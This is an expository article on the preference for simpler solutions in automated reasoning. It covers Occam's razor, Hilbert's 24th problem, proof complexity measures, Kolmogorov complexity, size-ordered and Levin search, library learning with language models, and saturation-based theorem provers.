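# Preferring simpler solutions in automated reasoning

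## Background: finding a solution, checking it and measuring its complexity

Automated reasoning is the branch of computer science that builds programs to draw logical conclusions and to find objects that meet a stated requirement. The object may be a proof of a theorem, a program or circuit that does a specified job, or a rule that accounts for a set of examples. Often many objects meet the requirement, or seem to, and people commonly set up the search to prefer the simplest.

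A formal proof is a sequence of formulas ending in the theorem. Each formula is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule of inference. Larry Wos, one of the founders of the field, illustrates the design of circuits and programs with a small puzzle in *Appendix: Conjectures concerning Proof, Design, and Verification*. The task is to design a circuit with three inputs and three outputs in which each output is the negation of the matching input, using any number of AND and OR gates but only two NOT gates. The theorem prover OTTER solved the puzzle, which Wos says he would not have solved himself.

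Finding rules that fit examples is a routine task in statistics and machine learning. Suppose a rule must turn 0 into 0 and 2 into 4. Doubling and squaring both do this, and so does a table that lists those two cases and returns 0 for every other number.

The theorem, the required behaviour of the circuit and the list of examples each serve as a specification, the conditions a solution must meet. A search program proposes candidates from its search space, the set of all candidates it could generate. A checker then compares each candidate with the specification. For proofs, the checker may be a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. For the circuit, testing all eight combinations of the three inputs is enough. For the rule, the checker can test a candidate only against the two examples.

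A candidate is a solution only if it does what the user asked for, which can require more than passing the check. The three rules above all pass on 0 and 2, but on 3 they give 6, 9 and 0, so at most one of them can be right. A false pass is a wrong candidate that passes the check. A candidate overfits when it satisfies the given examples or tests but fails on other cases. The lookup table is the standard example, but the doubling rule overfits just as badly if the user wanted squaring, even though it is about as simple as a rule can be.

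Finding a solution usually takes much more computation than checking one. In *Larry Wos*, Beeson, Bonacina and colleagues (2022) distinguish the derivation, which consists of every inference that a prover makes during its search, from the proof, which keeps only the inferences that lead to the conclusion. The prover has to generate the whole derivation, but a checker reads only the proof. If a prover has ten possible inferences at every point, a proof of six steps is one of a million sequences of that length, and verifying it takes six checks. In complexity theory, the general question is whether the classes P and NP are equal. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, and NP contains those for which it can verify a proposed answer within such a bound. Most researchers believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved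 it.

In first-order logic, the language of most theorem provers, a search may also run forever. Wos (2002) points out in *A Spectrum of Applications of Automated Reasoning* that when a prover finds no proof, its user still cannot be certain that none exists. Checking a solution can also require a search. Running a program on ten tests is quick, but showing that it behaves correctly on every possible input may require finding a proof.

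Simple solutions are said to be easier both to check and to find. The argument is that people will understand a short proof or program sooner and spot its errors more easily, and that a machine will process it faster. The search is also supposed to be easier, because a program that ignores every candidate above a certain size has fewer to examine. The doubling rule illustrates the risk of choosing the simplest candidate that passes the check, which may be wrong if the check is weak. How far any of these claims holds depends partly on what "simple" means, and the traditions behind the preference define it differently.

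### Where the preference comes from

Occam's razor is the maxim that simpler theories are better, other things being equal. It is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* finds only a very tenuous connection between him and the modern versions. The best-known wording is that entities should not be multiplied beyond necessity, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* separates two ways of reading it. The first is as advice to drop any part of a theory that explains nothing. Few people object to that, and it is like deleting a line of a proof that no later line uses. But most appeals to the razor in science rest on a stronger principle, that a theory with fewer parts is better even when every part of its rival explains something. This stronger principle needs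 a defence. The biologist Francis Crick, for example, thought the razor useful in physics but dangerous in biology.

Occam's razor may tell us to believe the simpler theory or only to work with it, and these recommendations need different kinds of defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, from parsimony, which concerns the number of kinds of things the theory postulates. The two can conflict. When astronomers postulated Neptune before anyone had observed it, they added an object but kept the laws of planetary motion simple. An elegant theory is easier to use and manipulate, and people hope for the same advantages from short proofs and programs. These advantages do not make the theory true, and whether a simple rule is more likely to be correct is a separate, statistical question.

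Mathematics has its own statement of the preference for simpler solutions, though hardly anyone knew of it for most of a century. David Hilbert drew up a famous list of unsolved problems for the 1900 International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris and published twenty-three of them. In *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem*, Thiele reports another that he found in Hilbert's notebooks. The problem is to find criteria of simplicity, or to prove that certain proofs are the simplest possible. Hilbert held that, under given conditions, "there can be but one simplest proof". He added that anyone with two proofs of a theorem should keep going until they have derived each from the other or seen exactly which conditions and aids each uses.

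Hilbert seems to have had in mind counting logical operations. He thought that one could use such a count to decide very well which proof of a theorem in elementary geometry, such as that of Pythagoras, is the simplest. The French mathematician Émile Lemoine had already counted operations in geometric constructions. In 1888 he reduced all ruler-and-compass constructions to five basic operations, such as placing an end of the compass at a given point, and measured each construction by its total number of operations.

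It is not known why Hilbert dropped the problem. Thiele doubts that he simply ran out of time and suspects that proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs, was not yet developed enough. Hilbert mentioned a criterion of simplicity again in a lecture of 1917, but *What is Hilbert’s 24th Problem?* (2018) finds very few traces of the problem in the work of Hilbert and his school. Thiele holds that a proof's simplicity depends not only on its length but also on its techniques, its generality, the novelty of its ideas and the reader's familiarity with the concepts. He cites the physicist Steven Weinberg, for whom simplicity belongs to ideas and not to the number of symbols. Hilbert was confident that the simplest proof is unique, but this also looks doubtful if simplicity is measured by counting steps, because two quite different proofs can have the same number.

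Wos, who spent his career at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, pursued the question by computer. For years he used OTTER, a prover written there by his colleague William McCune, to look for proofs that were shorter or otherwise more elegant than those already known. Beeson and colleagues suggest two likely motives: Wos had trained as a pure mathematician, in a culture that prizes elegance, and an automated prover returns the first proof it finds, which is rarely a good one. Kinyon (2018), in *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving*, says that in his experience the first proof is never simple.

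Wos's own reasons for preferring simpler proofs concern the people who read and use them. When OTTER found a 200-step proof in propositional logic, Wos remarked that few people would enjoy examining it closely, and after more than a year of intermittent work he had a 50-step proof. He thought that messy formulas make a proof harder to follow and may be a sign that nobody has yet discovered the lemmas that would tidy it. If a proof avoids a deep lemma, the reader does not have to master that lemma's proof. Wos also saw a use outside mathematics. When a proof constructs an object such as a circuit, a shorter proof often gives a design with fewer components, which he expected to be easier to verify. *Automating the search for elegant proofs* (1998), which describes how a proof in Boolean algebra was reduced from 816 steps to 100 with OTTER's help, also links shorter proofs to more effective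 algorithms.

These claims rest on an experienced practitioner's judgement, not on measurements of how well readers or checkers cope with long and short proofs. Wos called his proposals about circuits conjectures, admitted to minimal experience of circuit design, and denied any one-to-one correspondence between short proofs and simple designs. Few of his colleagues shared his interest in shorter and simpler proofs. According to Beeson and colleagues, developers of provers thought it more worthwhile to find proofs faster, and the field's annual competition has no award for the shortest or simplest proof.

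### Measures of complexity

A complexity measure is a rule that gives each candidate a number. A small proof will show how the common ones work. Take an operation, written x·y, that obeys four laws:

- (x·y)·z = x·(y·z)
- e·x = x
- x·e = x
- x·x = e

Exclusive-or is an operation of this kind. It compares two strings of bits place by place and writes 1 where they differ, and the string of zeros serves as e. The four laws imply that x·y = y·x, so order makes no difference. The proof below replaces expressions with equal ones. Because x, y and z stand for any elements, each line also holds with other expressions in their place.

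1. e·z = x·(x·z), from the first law and x·x = e
2. x·(x·z) = z, from line 1 and e·x = x
3. x·(y·(x·y)) = e, from the first law and x·x = e
4. y·(x·y) = x·e, from lines 2 and 3
5. y·(x·y) = x, from line 4 and x·e = x
6. x·y = y·x, from lines 2 and 5

Line 4 is the least obvious. Substituting y·(x·y) for z in line 2 turns the left side into x·(x·(y·(x·y))), and by line 3 everything after the first x· equals e.

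Each line of the proof is a clause, which is a formula in the form that a first-order theorem prover works with. The weight of a clause is the number of symbols in it, including the equality sign but not parentheses, so the first law has weight 11, as Kinyon computes it. The level of a proof is the length of its longest chain of inferences. In Wos's definition, input clauses have level 0, and each derived clause has a level one higher than the highest level among the clauses it was derived from. Lines 1 and 3 therefore have level 1, line 2 has level 2, and lines 4, 5 and 6 have levels 3, 4 and 5.

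| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Proof length | Inference steps | 6 |
| Level | Steps in the longest chain from a law to the conclusion | 5 |
| Maximum clause weight | Symbols in the heaviest derived clause | 9 |
| Proof size | Symbols in all derived clauses together | 48 |
| Variable richness | Most distinct variables in any one derived clause | 2 |
| Description length | Bits needed to write down the derived clauses | 144 |

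Description length is the number of bits a candidate takes up in a fixed language, and the figure of 144 is for one particular language. That language puts the operation sign and the equality sign before the two things they connect, so it needs no parentheses. The six lines then use only six different symbols (x, y, z, e, the operation sign and the equality sign). Three bits are enough to tell these apart, so 48 symbols take 144 bits. A more efficient code would need fewer bits, and a code that also recorded the justification of each line would need more. A common unit for proofs and programs written by language models is the token, a word or fragment of a word into which a model divides its text. Models divide text differently, so the same proof can have two token counts.

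Even proof length depends on conventions. By default, Prover9, McCune's successor to OTTER, does not count rewriting steps, which use a known equation to simplify a new formula. If removing e in lines 2 and 5 is treated as rewriting, the proof has length 4. A prover that works by contradiction would add a final step, where x·y = y·x contradicts the assumption that the theorem is false. Beeson and colleagues note that proof lengths can be compared only when the proofs use the same axioms and rules of inference, because a more powerful rule can do in one step what a weaker rule does in several.

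Wos considered a proof simpler if it reduced any of the first five quantities except level, other things being equal, and saw avoiding big lemmas or double negations as a further gain. Kinyon adds a measure based on the proof's graph, in which an arrow runs from each clause to the clauses that follow from it. A proof with fewer paths leading out of the axioms should be simpler. He expects this measure to follow length rather closely. He also suggests that a proof that argues directly from hypotheses to conclusion may be simpler than one that reasons backwards from a denial of the theorem, regardless of their lengths.

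In Kinyon's experience, the other measures tend to decrease as a proof gets shorter, but not always. He asks how to compare two proofs when one is a single clause shorter but has a much higher maximum clause weight. For example, one proof might have six clauses of weight 9 or less, and the other five clauses, one of which has weight 60. The second proof is simpler by length, but the first is simpler by maximum weight and by total size, since its six clauses have at most 54 symbols in total. A reader may well prefer the extra line to an equation of 60 symbols.

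Kinyon says the answer depends on the context, and he likens the search for simple proofs to an optimisation problem whose constraints balance the various measures. The measures do conflict in practice. After McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem, a long-open question about the axioms of Boolean algebra, Wos used OTTER to find shorter proofs. Beeson and colleagues recall from a talk by Wos that these proofs had very large clauses.

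Scientists have had the same difficulty with theories. Galileo thought circular planetary orbits were simpler than elliptical ones, while Kepler pointed out that ellipses let him use far fewer orbits and reduce all the motions to three laws. Each was right by his own measure, so an instruction to find the simplest candidate is incomplete unless it specifies a measure. The measure that suits a prover with little memory may not suit a person who wants to understand the proof.

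### Why every measure depends on a language

If line 2 of the proof above, x·(x·z) = z, were already available as a lemma, the proof could begin at line 3. Its length would fall from six lines to four and its size from 48 symbols to 32, although the theorem and the idea of the proof would be the same. The lemma does not help with proofs about the addition of whole numbers, where x + x is not generally zero, so adding it to a library shortens only some proofs.

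Definitions work in the same way. Suppose a 20-symbol expression occurs five times in a proof and is given a one-symbol name. The definition takes 22 symbols (the name, an equality sign and the expression) and the five occurrences take five, so the total falls from 100 symbols to 27. If the expression occurs only once, naming it increases the total from 20 symbols to 23. But if the definition is already in a library and isn't counted, even a single occurrence falls from 20 symbols to one. The essay *Occam's Razor* gives an example of this problem in ordinary language. "A witch did it" is a short sentence only because speaker and listener already share the word "witch" and all that it implies, and replacing the whole sentence with an invented word would make the explanation even shorter but no simpler.

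The same problem affects rules that fit examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a circle, which has the equation r = a in polar coordinates and x² + y² = a² in Cartesian ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a stranger case. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or blue and first observed after it; "bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. In English, "all emeralds are green" is simpler than the hypothesis that emeralds first observed after the date will be blue. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the second hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue" and the first needs the date, so which one is simpler depends on the language, and counting words cannot determine which language to use.

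Information theory offers a partial way out, which is to fix on the shortest of all possible descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in the programming language U. The language must be universal, which means that it can express any computation. The invariance theorem says that for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

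|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in U that reads and runs programs written in V. Such a program exists because U is universal. Placing it in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument with the languages swapped bounds the difference in the other direction. The constant c is the larger of the two interpreters' lengths, so it depends on the languages but not on x.

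This result is strong for very long objects. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the choice of language hardly affects the complexity of an object that needs a billion. But two short candidate proofs may differ by only 40 bits, so a constant of 10,000 bits allows either to be the simpler one, depending on the language.

For any candidate b, however complex, there is a universal language in which b has a complexity of one bit. Such a language can be built from any universal language U by making the single bit 0 a complete program that prints b, and making a 1 followed by any U-program do whatever that program does in U. The new language is still universal, and every other object's complexity is at most one bit higher than in U. This is consistent with the theorem, because the constant for this pair of languages is roughly the complexity of b in U. The theorem alone therefore cannot determine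 which of two short candidates is simpler.

Working languages aren't designed to make one candidate look simpler, but their libraries can have that effect because they give short names to whatever their developers happened to need. Kolmogorov complexity is also hard to use directly, since no algorithm can compute it for every object. Working systems therefore count steps, symbols, tokens or bits in one fixed language, and these counts are comparable only when both candidates draw on the same definitions and lemmas.

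## How a size limit shrinks the search

A search program can act on a preference for small candidates by generating them in order of size. This requires a language with finitely many symbols, so that there are finitely many candidates of each size, and a check that always finishes. Enumeration by size then works as follows:

1. Generate every candidate of size 1 and check each one.
2. If a candidate passes, return it and stop.
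3. Otherwise do the same for size 2, then size 3, and so on up to the limit.

Suppose a search must find an expression that turns 0 into 0 and 2 into 4. The language has one operation, multiplication, and two leaf symbols, x and 2. Leaf symbols are the variables and constants that operations combine, and the size of an expression here is the number of leaf symbols in it. The candidates of size 1 are x and 2, and both fail. Of the candidates of size 2, x·x, x·2 and 2·x pass, and 2·2 fails. Squaring and doubling are the same size, so a preference for smaller candidates doesn't favor either, and the search returns whichever it generates first.

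The search reaches a candidate only after rejecting every smaller one. The first candidate to pass is therefore a smallest passing candidate in that language, though it may still be a false pass.

A limit that is too low excludes every solution. With a limit of 1, the search above rejects x and 2 and returns nothing. This proves that no candidate within the limit passes, but a larger solution may still exist. If the check is weak and every solution lies above the limit, any candidate the search returns is a false pass. Theorem provers have a related limit on the weight of each clause, which can also remove a formula needed halfway through a proof.

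In program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification, this method is usually called bottom-up search. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) traces it to two tools, Transit and Escher. The search stores the programs it has built in a bank and combines them into larger ones, so it never has to recompute a part. The version in *HYSYNTH* (2024) orders programs by cost, the sum of their symbols' weights. If every symbol has weight 1, cost equals size.

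### Counting the candidates

An expression built from one binary operation is a tree. Each operation joins two parts, and the leaf symbols sit at the ends of the branches. A tree with n operations has n + 1 leaves. The number of possible shapes is the n-th Catalan number,

C(n) = (2n)! / (n! · (n + 1)!).

For n = 2 there are two shapes, (a·b)·c and a·(b·c). If the language has k leaf symbols, each of the n + 1 leaves can be any of them, so the number of expressions with n operations is

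C(n) · k^(n+1).

The table gives the counts for k = 2. The last column includes the two expressions that have no operation at all.

| Operations | Shapes | Expressions | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 22 |
| 3 | 5 | 80 | 102 |
| 4 | 14 | 448 | 550 |
| 9 | 4,862 | 4,978,688 | 5,840,806 |
| 10 | 16,796 | 34,398,208 | 40,239,014 |

Going from n operations to n + 1 multiplies the number of expressions by k(4n + 2)/(n + 2). For k = 2, this factor is 4 at the first step of the table and about 6.9 at the last. As n grows, (4n + 2)/(n + 2) approaches 4, so the factor approaches 4k, which is 8 for k = 2.

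Most of the work is therefore at the largest size. Lowering the limit from ten operations to nine removes about 85% of the candidates. All the smaller sizes together have only 17% as many candidates as there are with ten operations, so a user who does not know how large the solution is can start with a low limit and raise it gradually without wasting much time.

Real languages grow faster. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, study a language for drawing patterns on a grid of ten by ten cells. It has six basic shapes, three operations that combine two patterns and four that transform one. With b binary operations, the growth factor approaches 4kb, which is 72 here even without the four transformations. The paper counts programs by depth, the number of operations on the longest branch. A tree of depth d with every branch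 full has 2^d leaves and 2^d − 1 operations, so there are at least

6^(2^d) · 3^(2^d − 1)

programs of that depth. The formula gives 34,992 for depth 2, about 3.7 billion for depth 3 and about 4 × 10^19 for depth 4. A limit on depth is thus a much coarser setting than a limit on the number of operations.

### Discarding expressions that behave alike

Many of these expressions do the same thing. Two programs are observationally equivalent if they give the same output on every input in the examples. A bottom-up search runs each new program on the examples and discards it if the bank already holds an equivalent one. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* gives the example of a program that joins the empty string to its input. This program returns the input unchanged, so the search keeps the shorter program that is just the input.

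This can greatly reduce the number of expressions to test. In the multiplication language, with the inputs 0 and 2, every expression with n operations gives 2^(n+1) on the input 2. On the input 0, it gives 0 if it contains an x and 2^(n+1) if it does not. The search therefore keeps only two expressions for each number of operations. In a new expression with n operations, one operation joins a left part and a right part, and the other n − 1 can be divided between them in n ways. Each part is one of two stored expressions, so there are 4n new expressions to test. For one to ten operations the total is 220, or 222 with the two leaves, compared with 40,239,014 in the full enumeration. Multiplication is an extreme case because neither the order nor the grouping of the factors matters, and most languages have less redundancy.

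Discarding duplicates preserves the search's guarantee, as *EcoSearch* (2024) argues. A program's output on the examples depends only on its parts' outputs on the examples. Replacing a part with an equivalent part of equal or lower cost produces an equivalent program of equal or lower cost. The two parts must belong to the same grammatical category, since a number cannot replace a condition. By induction, for every program, the bank keeps an equivalent program of equal or lower cost.

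This equivalence holds only for the examples given. On inputs 0 and 2, x·x and x·2 give the same outputs, so the search keeps one and discards the other. If the user then adds an example that maps 3 to 9, only x·x is correct, and a search that kept x·2 must rebuild its bank with the new example.

The method also requires programs that can run. Bottom-up search has an advantage here, according to *Program Synthesis with Best-First Bottom-Up Search* (2023), because every program in its bank is complete. A top-down search starts from the overall structure and fills in the details later, so most of its candidates cannot run, and it has to use weaker tests of equivalence. *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* (2023) explains that bottom-up search has a similar problem with local variables. In a loop that counts with a variable i, the expression i + 1 has no output until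 the loop supplies a value for i, so the search cannot compare it with other expressions.

Even with duplicates removed, the number of candidate programs soon grows too large to search in a reasonable time. In *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis*, plain bottom-up search had not found the shortest solution to a string-editing task after 20 minutes.

### Levin's universal search

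Enumeration by size fails if a candidate can run forever, as programs in any universal language can. The search would start such a program and never reach the next. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a remedy now known as universal search. It runs all programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. A program n bits long gets a 2^(−n) share of the running time.

The search can run in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits and checks its output, giving a program of l bits 2^(i−l) steps. In phase 12, for example, a program of 10 bits gets four steps and a program of 12 bits gets one. No program in the language may be the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of 2^(−l) over all programs to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps.

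Suppose that a program of length l produces a solution, and that running it and checking the result takes t steps. The search finds it in the first phase i for which 2^(i−l) is at least t. This i is less than l + log₂ t + 1, and all the phases up to and including it take fewer than 2^(i+1) steps. The total cost is therefore less than

4 · 2^l · t.

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the program with the smallest product 2^l · t determines it. Adding one bit to the length l doubles this product, as does doubling the running time t. A 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps has a product of about a billion, while a 10-bit program that takes ten million steps has a product of about ten billion. The search therefore finds the 20-bit program first, although it is twice as long. Levin's method favors short programs only if they are not too slow.

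For a fixed program, the factor 2^l does not depend on the size of the problem, so universal search is as fast as the best program for the job, up to a constant factor. But the constant is too large for practical use unless the program is tiny. A program of twelve characters of ordinary text takes up about 100 bits, which makes the factor about 2^100, or about 10^30.

### Shorter solutions and larger vocabularies

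So far the language has stayed fixed, and within a fixed language a smaller solution does mean a shorter search. But people often shorten solutions by changing the language, usually by adding a lemma or a definition. This gives the search more choices at every step. Suppose for simplicity that a candidate is a sequence of steps and that every choice is open at every step:

| Choices per step | Steps in the solution | Sequences of that length | Bits |
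|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 10^12 | 39.9 |
| 14 | 8 | about 1.5 × 10^9 | 30.5 |
| 40 | 8 | about 6.6 × 10^12 | 42.6 |

With ten choices at each step, a twelve-step search space contains 10^12 sequences. If adding four choices per step shortens the solution to eight steps, the search space becomes almost 700 times smaller, but adding thirty for the same reduction makes it more than six times larger. The break-even point is between 31 and 32 total choices per step, since 31^8 is below 10^12 and 32^8 is above it.

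The last column shows why the number of steps is misleading. Picking one of m equally likely choices takes log₂ m bits, so a solution of s steps takes s · log₂ m bits. The eight-step solution with 40 choices is shorter in steps than the original but longer in bits, and the bits determine the size of the search space. Description length therefore predicts how much search a solution requires better than the number of steps does, provided that the code is the one the search uses. A search that tries likely choices first gives them shorter codes, and it can use a larger vocabulary without slowing down much if it seldom has to consider the rare entries.

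Adding an entry to the vocabulary also slows down every search whose solution does not use it. If a problem still needs twelve of the original steps, raising the number of choices per step from 10 to 14 makes the search space about 57 times larger (1.4^12). Whether a larger vocabulary helps depends on how often solutions use the additions.

Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, measured how a larger vocabulary affected five synthesis tools. They ran each tool on 180 problems with six grammars, from one that could state only equalities to one with arbitrary integer arithmetic, and allowed 30 minutes per run. Each problem was to find a loop invariant, a condition that remains true each time a loop repeats. With a richer grammar, the tools solved some problems they could not solve before, but each tool also failed on problems it had solved with a poorer one.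 Adding multiplication by a constant made the solver CVC4 fail on 21 such problems.

The researchers then compared pairs of successful runs of one of the tools, LoopInvGen, on the same problem. In 65% of the pairs, the run with the richer grammar was slower. In 67% of these slower cases, the tool needed no more rounds of proposing and testing candidates than it did with the simpler grammar, so Padhi and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the larger search space. In another 27%, it needed more rounds, which they attribute to overfitting.

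One problem tested by Padhi and colleagues shows that a grammar can be too small or too large. LoopInvGen found no invariant when the grammar allowed only equalities. It found one in 0.32 seconds when the grammar also allowed comparisons such as "less than", but took 68 seconds with full integer arithmetic. A grammar of intermediate strength took 2.48 seconds and led to the same invariant as full arithmetic, so the extra vocabulary slowed the search without improving the answer. Since nobody knows in advance which grammar is best, Padhi and colleagues interleaved several within a single search. On the invariant problems of a 2018 synthesis competition, the resulting tool solved more problems than the winner and was on average five times as fast.

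### Learned libraries

A search program can also build its own vocabulary by saving parts of solutions that are likely to be useful again. This is called library learning, and the best-known early system is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021. DreamCoder alternates between two phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, guided by a neural network. In the sleep phase, it looks for fragments that recur in those programs and adds them to the library, so that the next wake phase can use each one as a single symbol. DreamCoder learned text-editing and drawing tasks this way.

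To decide which fragments to save, such systems estimate how much each would shorten the solutions found so far. Hernandez Cano and colleagues score a fragment by multiplying its size by the number of solutions it occurs in, so a fragment of five symbols that occurs in four programs scores 20. They also prove that finding the single best fragment is NP-complete, even for programs with no nested structure, which means that a fast method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Later systems improve on DreamCoder in different ways, according to *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026). Stitch guarantees that the fragments it selects are optimal. Other work uses known equations to recognise the same structure in programs that express it differently, which Stitch does not do.

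Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested the effect of a library on search by reproducing two series of patterns, one of 14 and one of 16, in which later patterns shared parts with earlier ones. Enumeration by size without a library reached its computing limit at the seventh pattern of the first series and the ninth of the second. With a library of high-scoring fragments, the same kind of search completed both. The choice of fragments mattered, as a version that saved only finished solutions completed the first series but failed from the ninth pattern of the second onward, where the shared parts were not solutions themselves. A version that saved fragments at random failed on the last four patterns of the first series.

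Thirty people worked through each series and could save patterns for later use. In the first series, they needed an average of 3.9 operations per pattern, compared with 8.6 for programs written in the basic vocabulary. In the second, their most popular saved patterns were more useful across the whole series than the fragments chosen by the program, which scored them only on past solutions. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose what to save by anticipating future tasks. But the researchers designed both series around shared parts, so the experiments provide little evidence about problems that have less in common.

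On less orderly problems, systems that use language models have often failed to reuse what they saved. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined the published logs of LEGO-Prover, which writes proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle and stores lemmas for later problems. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but the model was given only 1,233 of them in its final, successful attempts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. They also reran TroVE, which writes Python programs for competition-style mathematics problems. Its final libraries contained 15 learned functions, and it successfully reused a learned function three times in 3,201 problems.

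Both systems had reportedly outperformed simpler methods. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) attributes the improvement to the amount of computation they used. Each attempt by LEGO-Prover used about six times as much computation as one by a comparable system without a library, and about 14 times as much with one of the language models. With GPT-4o, on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover scored 29.3% and the comparable system 23.1% when both had the same number of attempts. When both used the same amount of computation, the scores were 23.8% and 23.1%, a difference within the variation between runs.

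*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) reports a similar result for the other system. In the original comparison, TroVE scored 20% and direct programming without a library scored 12%. When both could call the language model 15 times per problem, direct programming scored 24%. TroVE scored 25% after the researchers corrected an error in how it selected answers, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

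These negative results concern two systems and the problems they were tested on. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the mathematics problems given to TroVE are too varied for new functions to help, and that Python's standard libraries already cover what the problems have in common. LEGO-Prover's lemmas seem to have been too specific, since the model used some of them, but almost never used the same one for more than one problem.

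DreamProver (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system for Lean, is designed to avoid such lemmas. It groups related lemmas from its earlier proofs, uses a language model to propose a more general lemma that covers each group, and proves that lemma before storing it. It also removes lemmas that it rarely uses, which keeps the library below 100 entries. In three areas of mathematics, an average of 58% of the stored lemmas appeared in proofs of new theorems, and 71% of the theorems the system proved relied on at least one. Its proofs were about half as long as those of Hilbert, an earlier system that breaks theorems into smaller goals but keeps no library, and it used 48% fewer tokens per problem. That figure excludes the tokens used to build the library, so the system saves tokens overall only if the library is used for many problems.

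An experiment with different versions of DreamProver's lemma library supports the point that a larger vocabulary makes search harder. Of 154 inequality problems, the system solved 104 with its normal library and 55 without one. When Zhang and colleagues switched off both the grouping of lemmas and the repeated refinement, it solved 53, because the library became too large for the system to find the useful entries. A language model still has to pick the right lemma from those available, even though it doesn't try each one in turn as an enumerating search does.

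Results for robot programs are also mixed. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models write control programs for simulated robots and save useful routines in a library for later tasks. The library helped most when a model's success rate on a task family was between 30% and 80% without it, adding 12 percentage points on average. It added 0.9 points above 80%, since there was little left to gain, and 3.0 points below 30%, where the models rarely reused what they had saved.

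The contents of the library could matter more than having one. On the hardest family of tasks, the model GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without a library, 42.4% with one it had written itself, and 60.6% with one written by another model, Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6-sol's library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects and had few checks on whether the robot had grasped them. In the failures that Wang and colleagues inspected, the model had carried over settings from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they stopped working.

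Unlike DreamProver, the robot system can save an entry without proving it correct, so mistakes can spread. In one run, Opus 5 used only sixteen trials to write a routine for detecting whether an object was in the right place. The routine reported success 699 times and was wrong in 91% of those cases. Every later session inherited it, and the run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but without the faulty routine reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

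## How theorem provers favour short formulas

A typical prover for first-order logic collects formulas that follow from its assumptions, whereas the searches described so far build complete candidates and check each one. The prover has no proof to measure until the last inference, so it can compare only the formulas themselves. It usually gives priority to those with the fewest symbols.

In a method called saturation, the prover negates the goal, adds the negation to the axioms and derives consequences from the combined set. If it reaches a contradiction, the axioms and the negated goal cannot all be true, so the goal follows from the axioms. If no inference adds anything new, the set is saturated and the search ends. A method is complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it finds a proof of every goal that has one. When a complete method saturates without a contradiction, the goal does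 not follow from the axioms. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) lists E, iProver, SPASS and Vampire as the most successful provers for first-order logic, and all four use saturation.

### The given-clause loop

The prover first converts every formula into clauses. A clause consists of one or more simple statements, or negations of them, joined by "or". The prover keeps a waiting list, which at first holds all the clauses, and a used list, which is empty. It then repeats these steps:

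1. Select a clause from the waiting list, called the given clause, and move it to the used list.
2. Combine it with clauses in the used list to derive new ones.
3. Simplify each new clause, mainly by replacing terms with smaller equal terms.
4. Test each new clause, and discard it if it is always true, if another clause already covers it or if it is too heavy.
5. Store the remaining new clauses in the waiting list.

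In a small invented problem, every shape x has a mirror image m(x), and the goal is to prove that m(m(m(a))) is blue, where a is a shape. The words "not" and "or" each count as one symbol.

| Clause | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blue(a) | Shape a is blue | 2 |
| 2. m(m(x)) = x | Mirroring a shape twice restores it | 5 |
| 3. not Blue(x) or Blue(m(x)) | The mirror image of a blue shape is blue | 7 |
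| 4. Blue(m(a)) or Larger(m(a), a) | The mirror image of a is blue or larger than a | 8 |
| 5. not Blue(m(m(m(a)))) | The negated goal | 6 |

Suppose the prover always selects the lightest clause, and the older one if two are equally light.

- **Round 1.** It selects clause 1. The used list is empty, so there is nothing to combine.
- **Round 2.** It selects clause 2, which yields nothing new with clause 1. But the prover can now use the equation for rewriting, and it shortens the negated goal to not Blue(m(a)), with weight 4.
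- **Round 3.** It selects the shortened goal. Clause 4 contains the matching statement Blue(m(a)) but is still waiting, so the prover does not combine the two.
- **Round 4.** It selects clause 3. With clause 1 this gives Blue(m(a)), and with the shortened goal it gives not Blue(a), both of weight 3. With clause 2 it gives "not Blue(m(x)) or Blue(x)", of weight 7. Combining clause 3 with itself gives "not Blue(x) or Blue(m(m(x)))". Rewriting turns this into "not Blue(x) or Blue(x)", which is always true, so the prover discards it. It also deletes clause 4, because Blue(m(a)) on its own says more.
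- **Round 5.** It selects Blue(m(a)), which contradicts the shortened goal.

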